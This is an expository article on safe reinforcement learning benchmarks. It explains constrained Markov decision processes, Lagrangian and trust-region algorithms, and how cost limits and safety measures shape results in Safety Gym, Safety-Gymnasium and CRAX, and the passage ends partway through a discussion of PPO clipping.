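# Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks: Testing Whether Safety Transfers to New Conditions

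## Constrained reinforcement learning and the benchmarks that test it

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which tallies harmful or risky events. The program must learn to earn reward while keeping the cost below a limit. Researchers compare algorithms on benchmarks, which are shared collections of simulated tasks with rules for training and scoring. They usually score a policy, the rule a trained program uses to choose its actions, in the same simulation where it was trained. The score therefore doesn't show whether the policy would stay safe on a heavier robot, or with a patient whose body responds differently to insulin.

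A task from Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used suite of simulated robots, illustrates the basic terms. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page describes a robot that moves around a flat arena containing a goal and, at the first constrained level, eight hazards, which are circles on the floor that the robot should avoid. The *state* is the whole situation at one moment: the robot's position and speed, and the locations of the goal and the hazards. The policy, a neural network, receives sensor readings of that state and returns an *action*, here a push forward or backward and a turn. The simulator then computes the next state and a *reward*, which is positive if the robot has moved closer to the goal and negative if it has moved away, with a bonus for reaching it. A new goal then appears elsewhere. After 1,000 steps the *episode* ends and the next one starts with a new layout. The total reward of an episode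 is its *return*, and training adjusts the network over millions of steps to increase the average return.

That reward does not depend on the hazards, so a straight line to the goal is the best route even if it crosses one. A designer could subtract a fixed penalty for every step inside a hazard, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei give two reasons against this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced the Safety Gym suite. First, there is no formula for calculating, before training, the penalty that will produce a desired level of safety. A penalty that is too small yields unsafe behavior, and one that is too large may stop the agent from learning anything. Second, a fixed penalty does nothing to keep the agent within safe bounds while it is still learning. They argue for specifying the safety requirement as a separate constraint.

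### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the mathematical form of the set-up above: states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function and a limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, brought this framework, which they take from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, to large neural-network policies. In the version that Ray and colleagues use for Safety Gym, the problem is

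$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\tau$ is a trajectory, the full record of one episode under that policy. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all episodes the policy could produce, which vary with the random layouts and any randomness in the policy's choices. Steps are indexed by $t$, the last step is $T$, and the reward at step $t$ is $r_t$. The cost $c_t$ is 1 if the robot is inside a hazard at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The cost limit is $d$, so with $d = 25$ the robot may spend on average 25 of its 1,000 steps, or 2.5%, inside hazards. The two averages are written $J_R(\pi)$ for reward and $J_C(\pi)$ for cost. Many algorithms internally use discounted sums, in which later steps count slightly less, while benchmark tables mostly report undiscounted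 totals.

Because the constraint applies to the average cost per episode, a policy with a cost of 100 in one episode and zero in the next three exactly meets a limit of 25. Stricter definitions of safety exist, but this one is the most common in practice.

The cost limit of $d = 25$ is low enough in this task to test whether an algorithm can handle constraints. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that, with the simplest robot, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores cost, reached a return of 26.32 at a cost of 48.20. TRPO-Lagrangian, a constrained algorithm, met the limit with a cost of 22.87, but its return was 18.99, about 28% lower. A limit is *binding* if a reward-maximizing policy would break it, as here. If the limit had been $d = 50$, plain PPO would have passed, so passing would not have shown that an algorithm can handle constraints.

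### How the algorithms keep cost down

The most common approach is the Lagrangian method. It replaces the fixed penalty with an adjustable one, the multiplier $\lambda$, and solves

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ J_R(\theta)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\theta)-d\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the policy network. The multiplier is a price: at $\lambda = 0.5$, one step inside a hazard cancels half a unit of reward. Training repeats a short loop.

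1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate its average reward and cost.
2. Adjust $\theta$ to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.
3. Change $\lambda$ in proportion to $J_C - d$, and never let it fall below zero.

Suppose $\lambda$ starts at zero and the third step uses a rate of 0.01. The robot at first drives straight through hazards, at an average cost of 48, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.01 × (48 − 25) = 0.23. It keeps rising until the penalty makes detours worthwhile. If the average cost then drops to 20, $\lambda$ falls by 0.05 and the robot can take slightly riskier routes again. The multiplier stops changing only when the average cost equals the limit, or when the policy meets the limit without any penalty and $\lambda$ stays at zero. In the second case, the method is ordinary reward maximization.

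In practice the multiplier often oscillates instead of settling. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that $\lambda$ accumulates past violations and so reacts late. It is still low when cost rises sharply and still high after cost has fallen, so both keep oscillating. They add one term for the current violation and another for how fast the cost is changing, a standard method in control engineering, and this damped the oscillations in their experiments. The oscillations matter when reading a results table because the final policy depends on where in the cycle training stopped.

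Trust-region methods impose the limit on each single update. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, looks only at policies close to the current one and picks the best of those whose estimated cost is within $d$. It comes with a proof that the new policy's cost exceeds the limit by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted size of the update, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $\epsilon$ the most that the new policy's choice of action changes expected future cost in any state. This is weaker than it sounds. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the settings that Ji and colleagues used, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times $\epsilon$, while a discounted cost of at most 1 per step can never total more than 100. Unless $\epsilon$ is tiny, the guarantee excludes nothing.

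The Safety Gym experiments fit that reading. Ray and colleagues measured how far each method's cost exceeded the limit on 18 tasks, using a scale on which unconstrained PPO scores 1. CPO scored 0.593, while two Lagrangian methods scored 0.026 and 0.018. They blame approximation errors for CPO's failure and note that the result contradicts the 2017 paper. Joshua Achiam is an author of both papers.

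Projection methods, such as the one in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020), first take a step that improves reward and then move the policy to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark, describes two other families. Penalty methods such as P3O raise a penalty coefficient while the policy violates the limit, instead of using a multiplier that can rise or fall. Alternating methods such as CRPO take a step that improves reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and a step that reduces cost when it is not.

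All of these mechanisms operate only during training. Once training ends, the policy is a fixed network, and no multiplier can increase the penalty on hazards if the environment changes and cost rises.

### The parts of a benchmark

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) lists algorithms, environments and metrics as the ingredients of a benchmark. A finer division will be useful later because comparisons can go wrong at each part. Safety Gym, as Ray and colleagues ran it, has the following parts.

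| Part | What it settles | Choice in Safety Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | Robots, tasks and layouts | 18 constrained environments: three robots, three tasks, two densities of unsafe objects |
| Cost signal | Which events count as unsafe, and how heavily | 1 for any step with an unsafe interaction, otherwise 0 |
| Cost limit | The highest average cost that still passes | 25 per episode of 1,000 steps |
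| Training budget | How much experience each algorithm gets | 10 million steps, or 100 million for the four-legged robot |
| Baselines | The existing methods that run under the same rules | PPO and TRPO without constraints, Lagrangian versions of both, and CPO |
| Test protocol | Which policies and episodes supply the numbers | Averages recorded throughout training, with three training runs per environment |
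| Scoring rule | How reward and cost combine into a ranking | Every policy over the limit ranks below every policy within it; return and cost during training decide the rest |

Readers most easily overlook the cost limit. Safety Gym's environments supply only the cost signal, and Ray and colleagues left users to choose the limit. Their own choice of 25 has become a convention, which Ji and colleagues kept in 2023 and Tomilin and colleagues in 2026. *SB-TRPO* (2025), however, uses Safety-Gymnasium tasks and the accompanying algorithm library but sets the limit to 0 for all ten baselines, because it aims for a policy that almost never incurs any cost. Its scores are not directly comparable with those obtained at a limit of 25, even when the environments and algorithms have the same names, because the algorithms are solving a different problem.

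The scoring rule can favor an agent that accomplishes essentially nothing. On the tasks with the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian kept its cost close to the limit but had a normalized return of 0.0, compared with 1 for unconstrained PPO. The rule still ranks PPO-Lagrangian higher, so reward and cost have to be read together.

### From gridworlds to Safety-Gymnasium

Today's suites descend from a much simpler one, introduced in the 2017 DeepMind paper *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues). The paper turned eight safety problems into grid worlds of at most ten by ten cells. In several of them, the reward deliberately omits something the designers care about, and a hidden performance function scores the agent on what they actually want. One of the eight problems concerns changed conditions. The agent learns to reach a goal past a lava lake, and the test then shifts the bridge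 across the lava by one cell. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step. After a million training steps, the two algorithms tested, A2C and Rainbow, averaged −78.5 and −72.5 on the shifted layouts. In some runs the agent headed straight into the lava, and in others it bumped against the same wall until the episode ended.

That was a strict test of transfer, in which agents trained on one layout and were evaluated on another with no further learning. The benchmarks that followed had a different aim. OpenAI released *Safety Gym* on 21 November 2019 as a set of tools for measuring progress toward agents that respect safety constraints *while training*. It reflected a concern that robots would one day learn in the real world, where every mistake during learning counts. *Safety Gym* replaced grid cells with simulated physics and continuous movement, and it made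 the constrained Markov decision process the field's common framework.

Safety Gym relied on a software interface that lost support after 2021. Safety-Gymnasium rebuilt the suite on current software and added new robots, camera input and tasks for several agents at once. Ji and colleagues released it with SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, and reported results on 54 environments. Newer suites apply the same framework in other settings. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) built *SafeOR-Gym*, a set of nine environments from operations research, the mathematics of planning in areas such as energy systems and supply chains. They found that current methods could handle some of the tasks but not others. CRAX (2026) runs robot tasks on graphics processors for speed.

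### What the usual protocol leaves open

Safety Gym redraws the layout at the start of every episode to prevent an agent from succeeding by memorizing one path, a concern with older benchmarks. A policy that keeps its cost under 25 across these random layouts has therefore learned something general about avoiding hazards.

But all those layouts come from the same distribution. In the first constrained level of the Goal task, the simulator places every object uniformly at random within the same square in both training and testing. The number of hazards and the robot never change. Leike and colleagues had seen this problem in 2017, when they chose not to train on many variants of the lava world. They reasoned that with enough variants in training, the test layout would be another draw from the training distribution and would require little generalization. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that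 they do not divide their layouts into a training set and a test set, although their software would allow it.

Later work has mostly kept this arrangement. *SB-TRPO* reports reward and cost averaged over the last 50 episodes of training. Tomilin and colleagues run 128 separate evaluation episodes with the final policy, which gives a cleaner estimate of the same quantity. Ray and colleagues did recommend two kinds of research on safe transfer. The first concerns how quickly an agent adapts when the safety requirements change, and the second concerns whether it remains cautious while learning a new task. The agent keeps learning in both, so neither covers a finished policy installed in a new machine without further training.

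The design of Lagrangian methods gives a reason to expect trouble under new conditions. These methods relax their penalty whenever cost falls below the limit, so a successful run tends to end just under it. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost of 22.87, against a limit of 25, is typical of what the method aims for, and a 10% rise would put it over the limit.

A *condition* is one setting of everything that can vary, such as the robot's mass or the grip of the floor, and a *population* is the set or distribution from which conditions come. The usual protocol estimates $J_C(\pi)$ for the population that the policy trained on. It does not test whether the same policy, with no further training, still satisfies $J_C(\pi)\le d$ under conditions that training never included, or measure the safety generalization gap, which is the change in the policy's safety from the training population to those new conditions.

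## What a benchmark counts as safe

The size of a safety generalization gap depends on how safety is measured. Most benchmarks use the average total cost per episode, but other measures are also reasonable, and the ranking of two policies can change with the measure. The cost limit matters just as much, because good and bad algorithms get similar scores when it is too loose or too tight.

### The measures in use

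*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing the safety constraint. Readers of benchmark results need to distinguish only five quantities. Let $C=\sum_t c_t$ be the total cost of one episode.

- **Expected total cost** is the average of $C$ over episodes. The constraint is $\mathbb{E}[C]\le d$, as in the previous section.
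- **Violation probability** is the share of episodes that break a rule. One version caps the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step. A stricter one requires $C\le d$ with probability 1, which mathematicians call *almost surely*.
- **Cost per step** applies a threshold at every moment, either to the average, $\mathbb{E}[c_t]\le \xi_t$ for every $t$, or to every single outcome. The threshold $\xi_t$ may change over time, as a speed limit does along a road.
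- **Tail cost** is the average of $C$ over the worst episodes only, for instance the worst 5%. If that share shrinks to a single episode, tail cost becomes worst-case cost. It is not among the seven formulations in the survey.
- **Cost during training** adds up what all the earlier versions of the policy did while the algorithm was still learning.

An inequality connects the first two. The probability that an episode contains at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities for the separate steps, and that sum is the expected number of unsafe steps:

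$$\mathbb{P}(\text{any unsafe step})\le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

A designer who wants at most 5% of episodes to contain a violation can therefore set an expected-cost limit of 0.05. At the usual limit of 25, the inequality only shows that the probability of a violation is at most 25, which is true of any probability. The usual limit also permits a policy that incurs a cost of 26 in 25 of every 26 episodes and zero in the other. This policy passes because its average cost is exactly 25, even though its cost exceeds 25 in 96% of episodes.

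A limit on an episode's total cost can be rewritten as a limit on each step. The agent starts the episode with a budget of 25, subtracts each cost as it occurs, and may never incur a cost larger than what remains. Wachi and colleagues prove that the two forms are equivalent. Sauté RL applies this idea by adding the remaining budget to the policy's observations. It aims to keep every episode within the limit, but a PPO version that Tomilin and colleagues ran on CRAX kept even the average cost within the limit on only a quarter of the tasks.

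### Two policies and five verdicts

Suppose that episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25. Policy A has zero cost in 95 of 100 episodes and a cost of 400 in the other five. Policy B has a cost of 26 in every episode.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 20 (passes) | 26 (fails) | A |
| Share of episodes above 25 | 5% | 100% | A |
| Share of episodes with any cost | 5% | 100% | A |
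| Average cost of the worst 5% | 400 | 26 | B |
| Worst episode | 400 | 26 | B |

The ranking reverses for tail cost and worst-case cost. If the limit of 25 applies to tail cost, both policies still fail, but B exceeds it by 1 and A by 375. With a limit of 30, both would pass on average cost, but only B would pass on tail cost.

Whether A meets a per-step cost limit depends on when its costs occur. Spreading the limit of 25 over 1,000 steps allows an average cost of 0.025 at each step. If B's cost is spread evenly, it averages 0.026 per step and just fails. If A's bad steps fall at different times in different episodes, its cost averages 0.02 per step and it passes. But if every bad episode incurs its cost over the same final 400 steps, A averages 0.05 per step there, twice the limit. Neither column shows the cost during training, which depends on how the policies were trained.

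The better policy depends on what the cost represents. If it represents battery drain or wear on a joint, the average is a sensible measure and A is better. If each unit represents another moment of pressing against a person, A's five bad episodes are far worse than anything B does.

Real policies can resemble Policy A. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) explains that episode costs tend to have heavy tails because a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to be in a dangerous position for the next steps too, so costs accumulate. The results in *SB-TRPO* contain a likely example. On Car Circle, where a wheeled robot earns reward for circling inside a boundary, PPO-Lagrangian finished 86% of its episodes with no cost, yet its average cost was 22, so the remaining 14% must have averaged about 157. TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower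 average cost, 18, but more of its episodes, 19%, had a violation. Which algorithm looks safer therefore depends on the measure. These figures pool five training runs that differed considerably, so part of the contrast may come from differences between runs rather than between episodes of one policy.

A heavy tail also makes the average hard to estimate. In the 128-episode test that Tomilin and colleagues use, Policy A would fail whenever eight or more episodes went wrong. This would happen about 31% of the time, even though its true average is 20, while Policy B would fail every time.

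### Setting the limit to zero

One way to avoid choosing between average and probability is to set the cost limit $d$ to zero. Because costs are never negative, the average can be zero only if an episode has zero cost with probability one. The expected-cost constraint and the almost-sure constraint are therefore equivalent at $d=0$.

*SB-TRPO* (December 2025) adopts a limit of zero because it considers any collision with a person unacceptable. It also argues that a positive limit turns part of the problem definition into a setting that researchers tune until learning works. The level at which learning works varies widely, from well below 1 on the speed-limit tasks to around 10 on Point Push and around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks.

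When CPO finds no safe policy nearby, it takes a recovery step that reduces cost as fast as possible and ignores reward. Each SB-TRPO update requires only a fixed fraction of that reduction, 75% in the main experiments, and uses the remaining room to improve reward.

The paper scores policies by two numbers. For $N$ episodes with returns $R_i$ and costs $C_i$,

$$\text{safety probability}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1[C_i=0],\qquad \text{safe reward}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N R_i\,\mathbf 1[C_i=0],$$

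where $\mathbf 1[C_i=0]$ is 1 for an episode without cost and 0 otherwise. Safe reward is easy to misread as the average return of the safe episodes. It is the average over all episodes, with every violating episode counted as zero.

The experiments covered seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks and ten baselines, with 20 million training steps and five training runs for each. The table gives safe reward, then safety probability, for SB-TRPO and three of the baselines. CUP is a projection method.

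| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 11 / 0.81 | 7.1 / 0.75 |
| Point Push | 0.33 / 0.79 | −1.2 / 0.77 | −0.49 / 0.78 | 0.12 / 0.67 |
| Car Push | 0.38 / 0.71 | −1.3 / 0.93 | −0.19 / 0.89 | −0.01 / 0.47 |
| Point Goal | 1.6 / 0.68 | −1.3 / 0.86 | 0.09 / 0.79 | 0.95 / 0.15 |
| Car Goal | 1.4 / 0.66 | −0.73 / 0.82 | 0.23 / 0.75 | 0.93 / 0.15 |
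| Hopper Velocity | 860 / 1.00 | 880 / 1.00 | 72 / 0.60 | 1,000 / 0.72 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 48 / 0.98 | −3.8 / 0.99 | 1.3 / 0.33 | 34 / 0.90 |

SB-TRPO gives the best balance on most tasks, but it still incurs some cost on the hard ones. On Point Goal, 32% of its episodes contain a violation, yet its average cost of 18 would meet the conventional limit of 25. The paper recommends adding safeguards at deployment.

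Safe reward can be misleading when returns are negative, because a violation raises the score to zero. In a side experiment on Swimmer Velocity, TRPO-Lagrangian broke the speed limit in every episode and so scored 0.0, better than the −3.8 of CPO, which kept to the limit in 99% of episodes. The paper therefore excludes methods with a safety probability under 50% when it picks the best safe reward.

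The zero cost limit also causes a problem for the baselines, because cost can never fall below zero and so a Lagrange multiplier can only go up. In the side experiment, four baselines had a limit of 15 instead. On Point Goal, this raised the safe reward of RCPO, a Lagrangian method, from about zero to 1.0, with a safety probability of 0.71. SB-TRPO's figures there are 1.6 and 0.68, so much of its lead on that task had come from the zero limit. On Swimmer Velocity, the same change lowered the safety probability of all four baselines to below 0.01, presumably because a swimmer that may break the speed limit for 15 steps does so a little in every episode, much as Policy B does.

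### Limits that are too loose or too tight

On two of CRAX's eight tasks, a policy that only maximizes reward stays within the cost limit of 25 at the easiest level. In Humanoid Height, a two-legged robot moves forward under a low ceiling and incurs cost when it rises too high. In Walker Pathway, a walker has to step around hazard zones. Unconstrained PPO ended with an average cost of 20.2 on Humanoid Height and 15.0 on Walker Pathway. Every constrained method also met the limit on these tasks, but this is little evidence that the methods make a policy safer.

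The rewards on Humanoid Height still differ greatly, with PPO earning 5,230 and PPO-Lagrangian 2,793. Yet no method's average cost exceeded the limit there, even during training, so the multiplier should have stayed near zero and the two algorithms should have behaved much alike. The gap probably reflects implementation details or variation between training runs rather than a loss of reward caused by the safety constraint.

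Whether a limit binds depends on the task's settings as well as its value. At the next level of Humanoid Height, the ceiling drops from 1.30 to 1.15 meters, PPO's cost rises to 52.1, and the same limit of 25 now binds. On Walker Pathway, it binds only from the third level. Tomilin and colleagues retrained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. A limit of 15 would bind even on the easiest version of Humanoid Height, where PPO's cost is 20.2. PPO-Lagrangian adapted to all three limits, but it lost much more reward when the limit was tightened by 10 than it gained when the limit was loosened by 10. A ranking obtained at 25 therefore may not hold at 15.

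A limit can also be too tight for any algorithm to do well. Li and colleagues study a setting where the designer cannot write down the cost function, so the algorithm infers it from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. Their main experiments set the limit at 5 for three running robots, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. As a check, they repeated all the experiments with a limit of 20 for every task. They used PPO-Lagrangian as the reference because it had access to the true cost.

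| Task | Method | Return at the task's own limit | Return at a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | PPO-Lagrangian, true cost | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Push | Their method, PbCRL | 3.20 | 1.77 |
| Push | RLSF | 1.07 | 0.73 |
| Push | PPO-BT | 4.09 | 1.90 |
| Button | PPO-Lagrangian, true cost | 8.96 | 2.62 |
| Button | Their method, PbCRL | 8.73 | 1.78 |
| Button | RLSF | −2.01 | −2.73 |
| Button | PPO-BT | 9.01 | 1.97 |

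Li and colleagues conclude that returns collapsed and the methods became indistinguishable, which is true of the three better methods' returns but not their costs. PPO-BT exceeded the cost limit on both tasks, with 28.2 on Push and 25.7 on Button, while PbCRL stayed within about one unit of the limit. For the running robots, a limit of 20 was looser than their own limit, and PPO-Lagrangian's return rose by between 1% and 7%.

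These results support choosing limits task by task, but they also support the complaint in *SB-TRPO*. A researcher who picks 40 for Button because all algorithms look bad at 20 has chosen the limit by its effect on the results. That is legitimate for ranking algorithms, since a test they all fail can't rank them, but it is a poor way to judge whether a policy is fit for use. For that, the limit has to come from someone who knows how much harm is tolerable, and if no algorithm can earn a useful reward within it, the researcher should report that as the result.

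Even with a well-chosen limit, some results fall just above or below it, because constrained methods aim for it. On the easiest version of CRAX's Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian passed with a cost of 24.9 and a reward of 34.3. FOCOPS, a trust-region method, had the highest reward, 37.2, but failed with a cost of 25.1. Unconstrained PPO earned slightly less reward than FOCOPS, with a cost of 100.4. Reporting only pass or fail groups FOCOPS with PPO and hides how close its cost was to PPO-Lagrangian's.

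### Cost during training

All the scores so far describe the end of training. Tomilin and colleagues add a measure of what happened on the way, which they call cumulative violation:

$$\mathrm{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\;0\big)\,dt.$$

Training runs from step $T_0$ to step $T_1$, and $\hat C(t)$ is the policy's average episode cost at step $t$. The score is the excess over the limit, averaged over all of training and divided by the limit. A score of 0 means that the average cost never exceeded the limit. With a limit of 25, an algorithm that has a cost of 275 for the first tenth of training and stays within the limit afterwards scores 0.1 × 250/25 = 1, the same as an algorithm with a cost of 50 throughout.

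Like the average, this measure can miss episodes that exceed the limit, because the formula subtracts the limit after averaging over episodes. An algorithm whose policy behaved like Policy A throughout training would score 0. The formula also divides by $d$, so the measure is undefined when the limit is zero.

Final scores can leave out safety violations that happened during training. In Humanoid Velocity, a running robot has to obey a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues computed overshoot during training for four methods, all of which finished within the cost limit, with final costs of 12.0 for PPO-Lagrangian, 14.3 for its PID version, 19.3 for P3O and 3.1 for FOCOPS. All except FOCOPS exceeded the limit during training. P3O's average overshoot was larger than the limit itself, which adds up to more than six million units of excess cost over 500 million steps, in episodes of at most 2,000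 steps. FOCOPS learned very little, with a final reward of 228 against 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian.

Whether safety violations during training matter depends on where the learning happens. Wachi and colleagues divide algorithms into those that aim for safety once training has converged and those that try to guarantee it throughout, usually with per-step constraints. A robot that learns on a factory floor needs the second kind. *SB-TRPO* disregards safety during training because it assumes a simulator, where collisions hurt nobody. The same assumption suits tests of transfer, which evaluate a finished policy under new conditions. Cumulative violation during training does not measure how safe the policy is under those conditions, and a policy that committed many violations in training may transfer as well as any other.

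### The policy that does nothing

A robot that never moves satisfies almost any safety constraint. If it starts outside the hazards, its expected cost, violation probability, tail cost and training cost are all zero. It is also useless, and algorithms trained under a tight cost limit often learn nearly the same behavior.

*SB-TRPO* gives a small example of how this happens. From a starting state, an agent can move to a second state, where one action earns a reward safely and another risks a cost. The best policy moves to the second state and takes the safe action. CPO begins with a policy that sometimes chooses badly in both states. Visiting the second state less often reduces cost immediately, and CPO's updates can never make the visit more likely again, so the agent learns to avoid the only state where it could earn a reward. Recordings of the trained robots fit this account. On Car Circle,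 CPO's robot shuffled back and forth near the center of the circle. On Car Goal, it kept away from the area with the goals and hazards, and on Swimmer Velocity, it sometimes stayed in place or swam backward.

On Point Goal, six of the ten baselines scored worse than a motionless robot would have on both safe reward and safety probability. Such a robot would earn about zero in the Goal tasks, while those six had a negative safe reward, and none had a safety probability above 0.88.

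Summary tables can hide how little reward a safe method earns. At the hardest level of CRAX's Spider Lift, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping four of its feet off the ground. Unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 15.6 at a cost of 135.9, while the five methods that met the cost limit earned between 0.0 and 0.1. CRAX's overview lists PPO-Lagrangian as safe on 100% of the hardest tasks, including Spider Lift. It also gives a win to the safe method with the highest reward on each task, and one of P3O's three wins at this level is for its 0.1 on Spider Lift.

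Most researchers now report reward and cost together, as is usually recommended, but these numbers need baselines. Unconstrained PPO shows how much reward is available when safety does not count. A motionless robot marks the other end of the scale, but benchmark tables rarely include it. With both baselines, a reader can see that 0.1 on Spider Lift is no achievement. Single scores that combine reward and safety are convenient for ranking, but they can favor the wrong policy in extreme cases, as safe reward shows.

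A policy that does nothing can be especially misleading in tests of whether safety transfers. A robot that stands still on one floor will stand still on a more slippery one, so its safety generalization gap is zero, the best possible result. An algorithm that becomes more cautious can therefore appear to generalize better. This problem does not arise in every task, since withholding insulin from a patient who needs it is dangerous. In navigation tasks, though, a small gap is weak evidence that safety transfers unless the policy still reaches its goals under the new conditions.

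## What a shared simulator and shared baselines hold equal

To attribute a difference in scores to the algorithms, a study must keep everything else the same, including the software, the safety measure and the cost limit. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou et al., 2023) compared its own version of PPO with the versions in two established libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. On the same simulated four-legged robot, OmniSafe's version earned an average return of 4,296, Tianshou's 2,607 and Stable-Baselines3's 1,781. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, OmniSafe's version scored lowest, with 3,507 against Tianshou's 6,299 and Stable-Baselines3's 5,075. PPO ignores cost, so these gaps have nothing to do with safety. Settings explain part of them, since Stable-Baselines3 ran with parameters chosen for each robot and OmniSafe with one set for all. A study that took its new safe algorithm from one library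 and its baseline from another could find a gap this large even if both handled cost equally well.

### What a unified simulator fixes

A *unified simulator* is a set of tasks with one physics engine, one interface, one cost signal and one set of algorithm implementations. Each shared part removes a possible explanation for a difference between two algorithms' results.

| Shared part | Explanation it removes |
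|---|---|
| Physics engine | One robot had better grip or softer collisions |
| Interface | One policy had better sensor readings, or a different range of actions |
| Cost signal | The two studies counted different events as unsafe |
| Algorithm implementations | One program had better code for the steps that both algorithms share |

Safety-Gymnasium supplies the engine, the interface and the cost signal, and its companion library SafePO supplies the algorithms. SafePO keeps each algorithm in its own file so that a reader can follow it from start to finish. OmniSafe, from much the same team, is built from interchangeable modules instead. To try Sauté RL, a user replaces only the module that connects the algorithm to the environment. The two libraries agree well on at least one result. On Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task, TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 18.99 and a cost of 22.87 in SafePO, compared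 with 18.51 and 22.98 in OmniSafe.

Scores from shared code can still mean different things. OmniSafe includes algorithms that stop an episode once its cost goes out of range, and Ji and colleagues note that some of these therefore have a cost of exactly 25.00. Because that figure comes from stopping the episode, it is not evidence that the policy had learned to avoid hazards.

Even in a unified simulator, differences between algorithms' results may also come from tuning, network size, training budget or the choice of cost limit. The training budget is hard to equalize because algorithms can take very different amounts of computing time for the same number of steps. Tomilin and colleagues gave PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian 500 million steps each in CRAX. SAC stores past experience and, in their set-up, learned from each stored step 16 times on average. SAC-Lagrangian earned 4,988 on Humanoid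 Height, against 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian. But SAC takes longer to train. On a task with a robot arm, SAC without constraints took 41 minutes and PPO took 13. An equal number of steps is the right rule if experience is scarce, as it is on a real robot. In a fast simulator, computing time is scarcer, and equal training time would favor PPO.

### How CRAX is built

CRAX is the most thorough recent attempt at a unified simulator for safe reinforcement learning. It has eight evaluation tasks, each with three difficulty levels that differ mainly in one parameter.

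| Task | Reward for | Cost for | Change from level 1 to level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | Reaching goals in an arena | Entering or touching hazards | 12 hazards become 20, of which 8 are solid |
| Point Push | Pushing a block to a goal | Entering or touching hazards | The goal starts to move, and then moves faster |
| Point Circle | Circling at a set radius | Leaving the boundary or entering hazards | The boundary shrinks and two hazards appear |
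| Humanoid Velocity | Moving forward | Breaking a speed limit | The limit drops from 1.41 to 0.71 m/s |
| Humanoid Height | Moving forward | Rising above a ceiling | The ceiling drops from 1.30 to 1.00 m |
| Walker Pathway | Walking forward | Stepping in hazard zones, or falling | The largest gap between zones shrinks from 6 to 2 m |
| Spider Lift | Walking forward | Putting restricted feet on the floor | Two restricted feet become four |
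| Reacher Reach | Moving an arm to a target | Overlapping hazards with the arm | 4 hazards become 10 |

The robot normally receives numerical sensor readings, but it can also receive small camera images, either from its own position or from outside. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, not even PPO without constraints, so image results on those tasks can't separate good safe algorithms from bad ones.

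Seven safe algorithms run alongside unconstrained PPO. Five have appeared already: PPO-Lagrangian, Sauté RL, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO. The other two are PPO-Lagrangian with the damped multiplier of Stooke and colleagues, and PPOCost, which subtracts cost from reward at a fixed weight of 1. All use the same policy network, with four layers of 32 units.

CRAX is fast because both the simulation and the learning run on a graphics processor, with 2,048 copies of the task in parallel. Tomilin and colleagues timed it against Safety-Gymnasium on three shared tasks, using identical hardware. Safety-Gymnasium was faster with only a few copies, but it peaked at between 3,000 and 20,000 steps per second and ran out of memory beyond 256 copies. CRAX peaked at about 340,000 steps per second on Humanoid Velocity and about a million on the other two tasks, which is 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's peak. The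 full evaluation took two weeks on one processor, and they estimate that it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium. This speed makes it practical to repeat whole experiments under different settings, and doing so in CRAX changed the ranking.

### One setting that reorders the ranking

PPO limits how far a single update can change the policy. For each action it took, it computes the ratio $\rho$ of the action's new probability to its old one, and an estimate $A$ of how much better than average the action turned out. It then maximizes the average of

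$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, a good action earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 30%. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the credit stops at 10%, so the policy changes in smaller steps.

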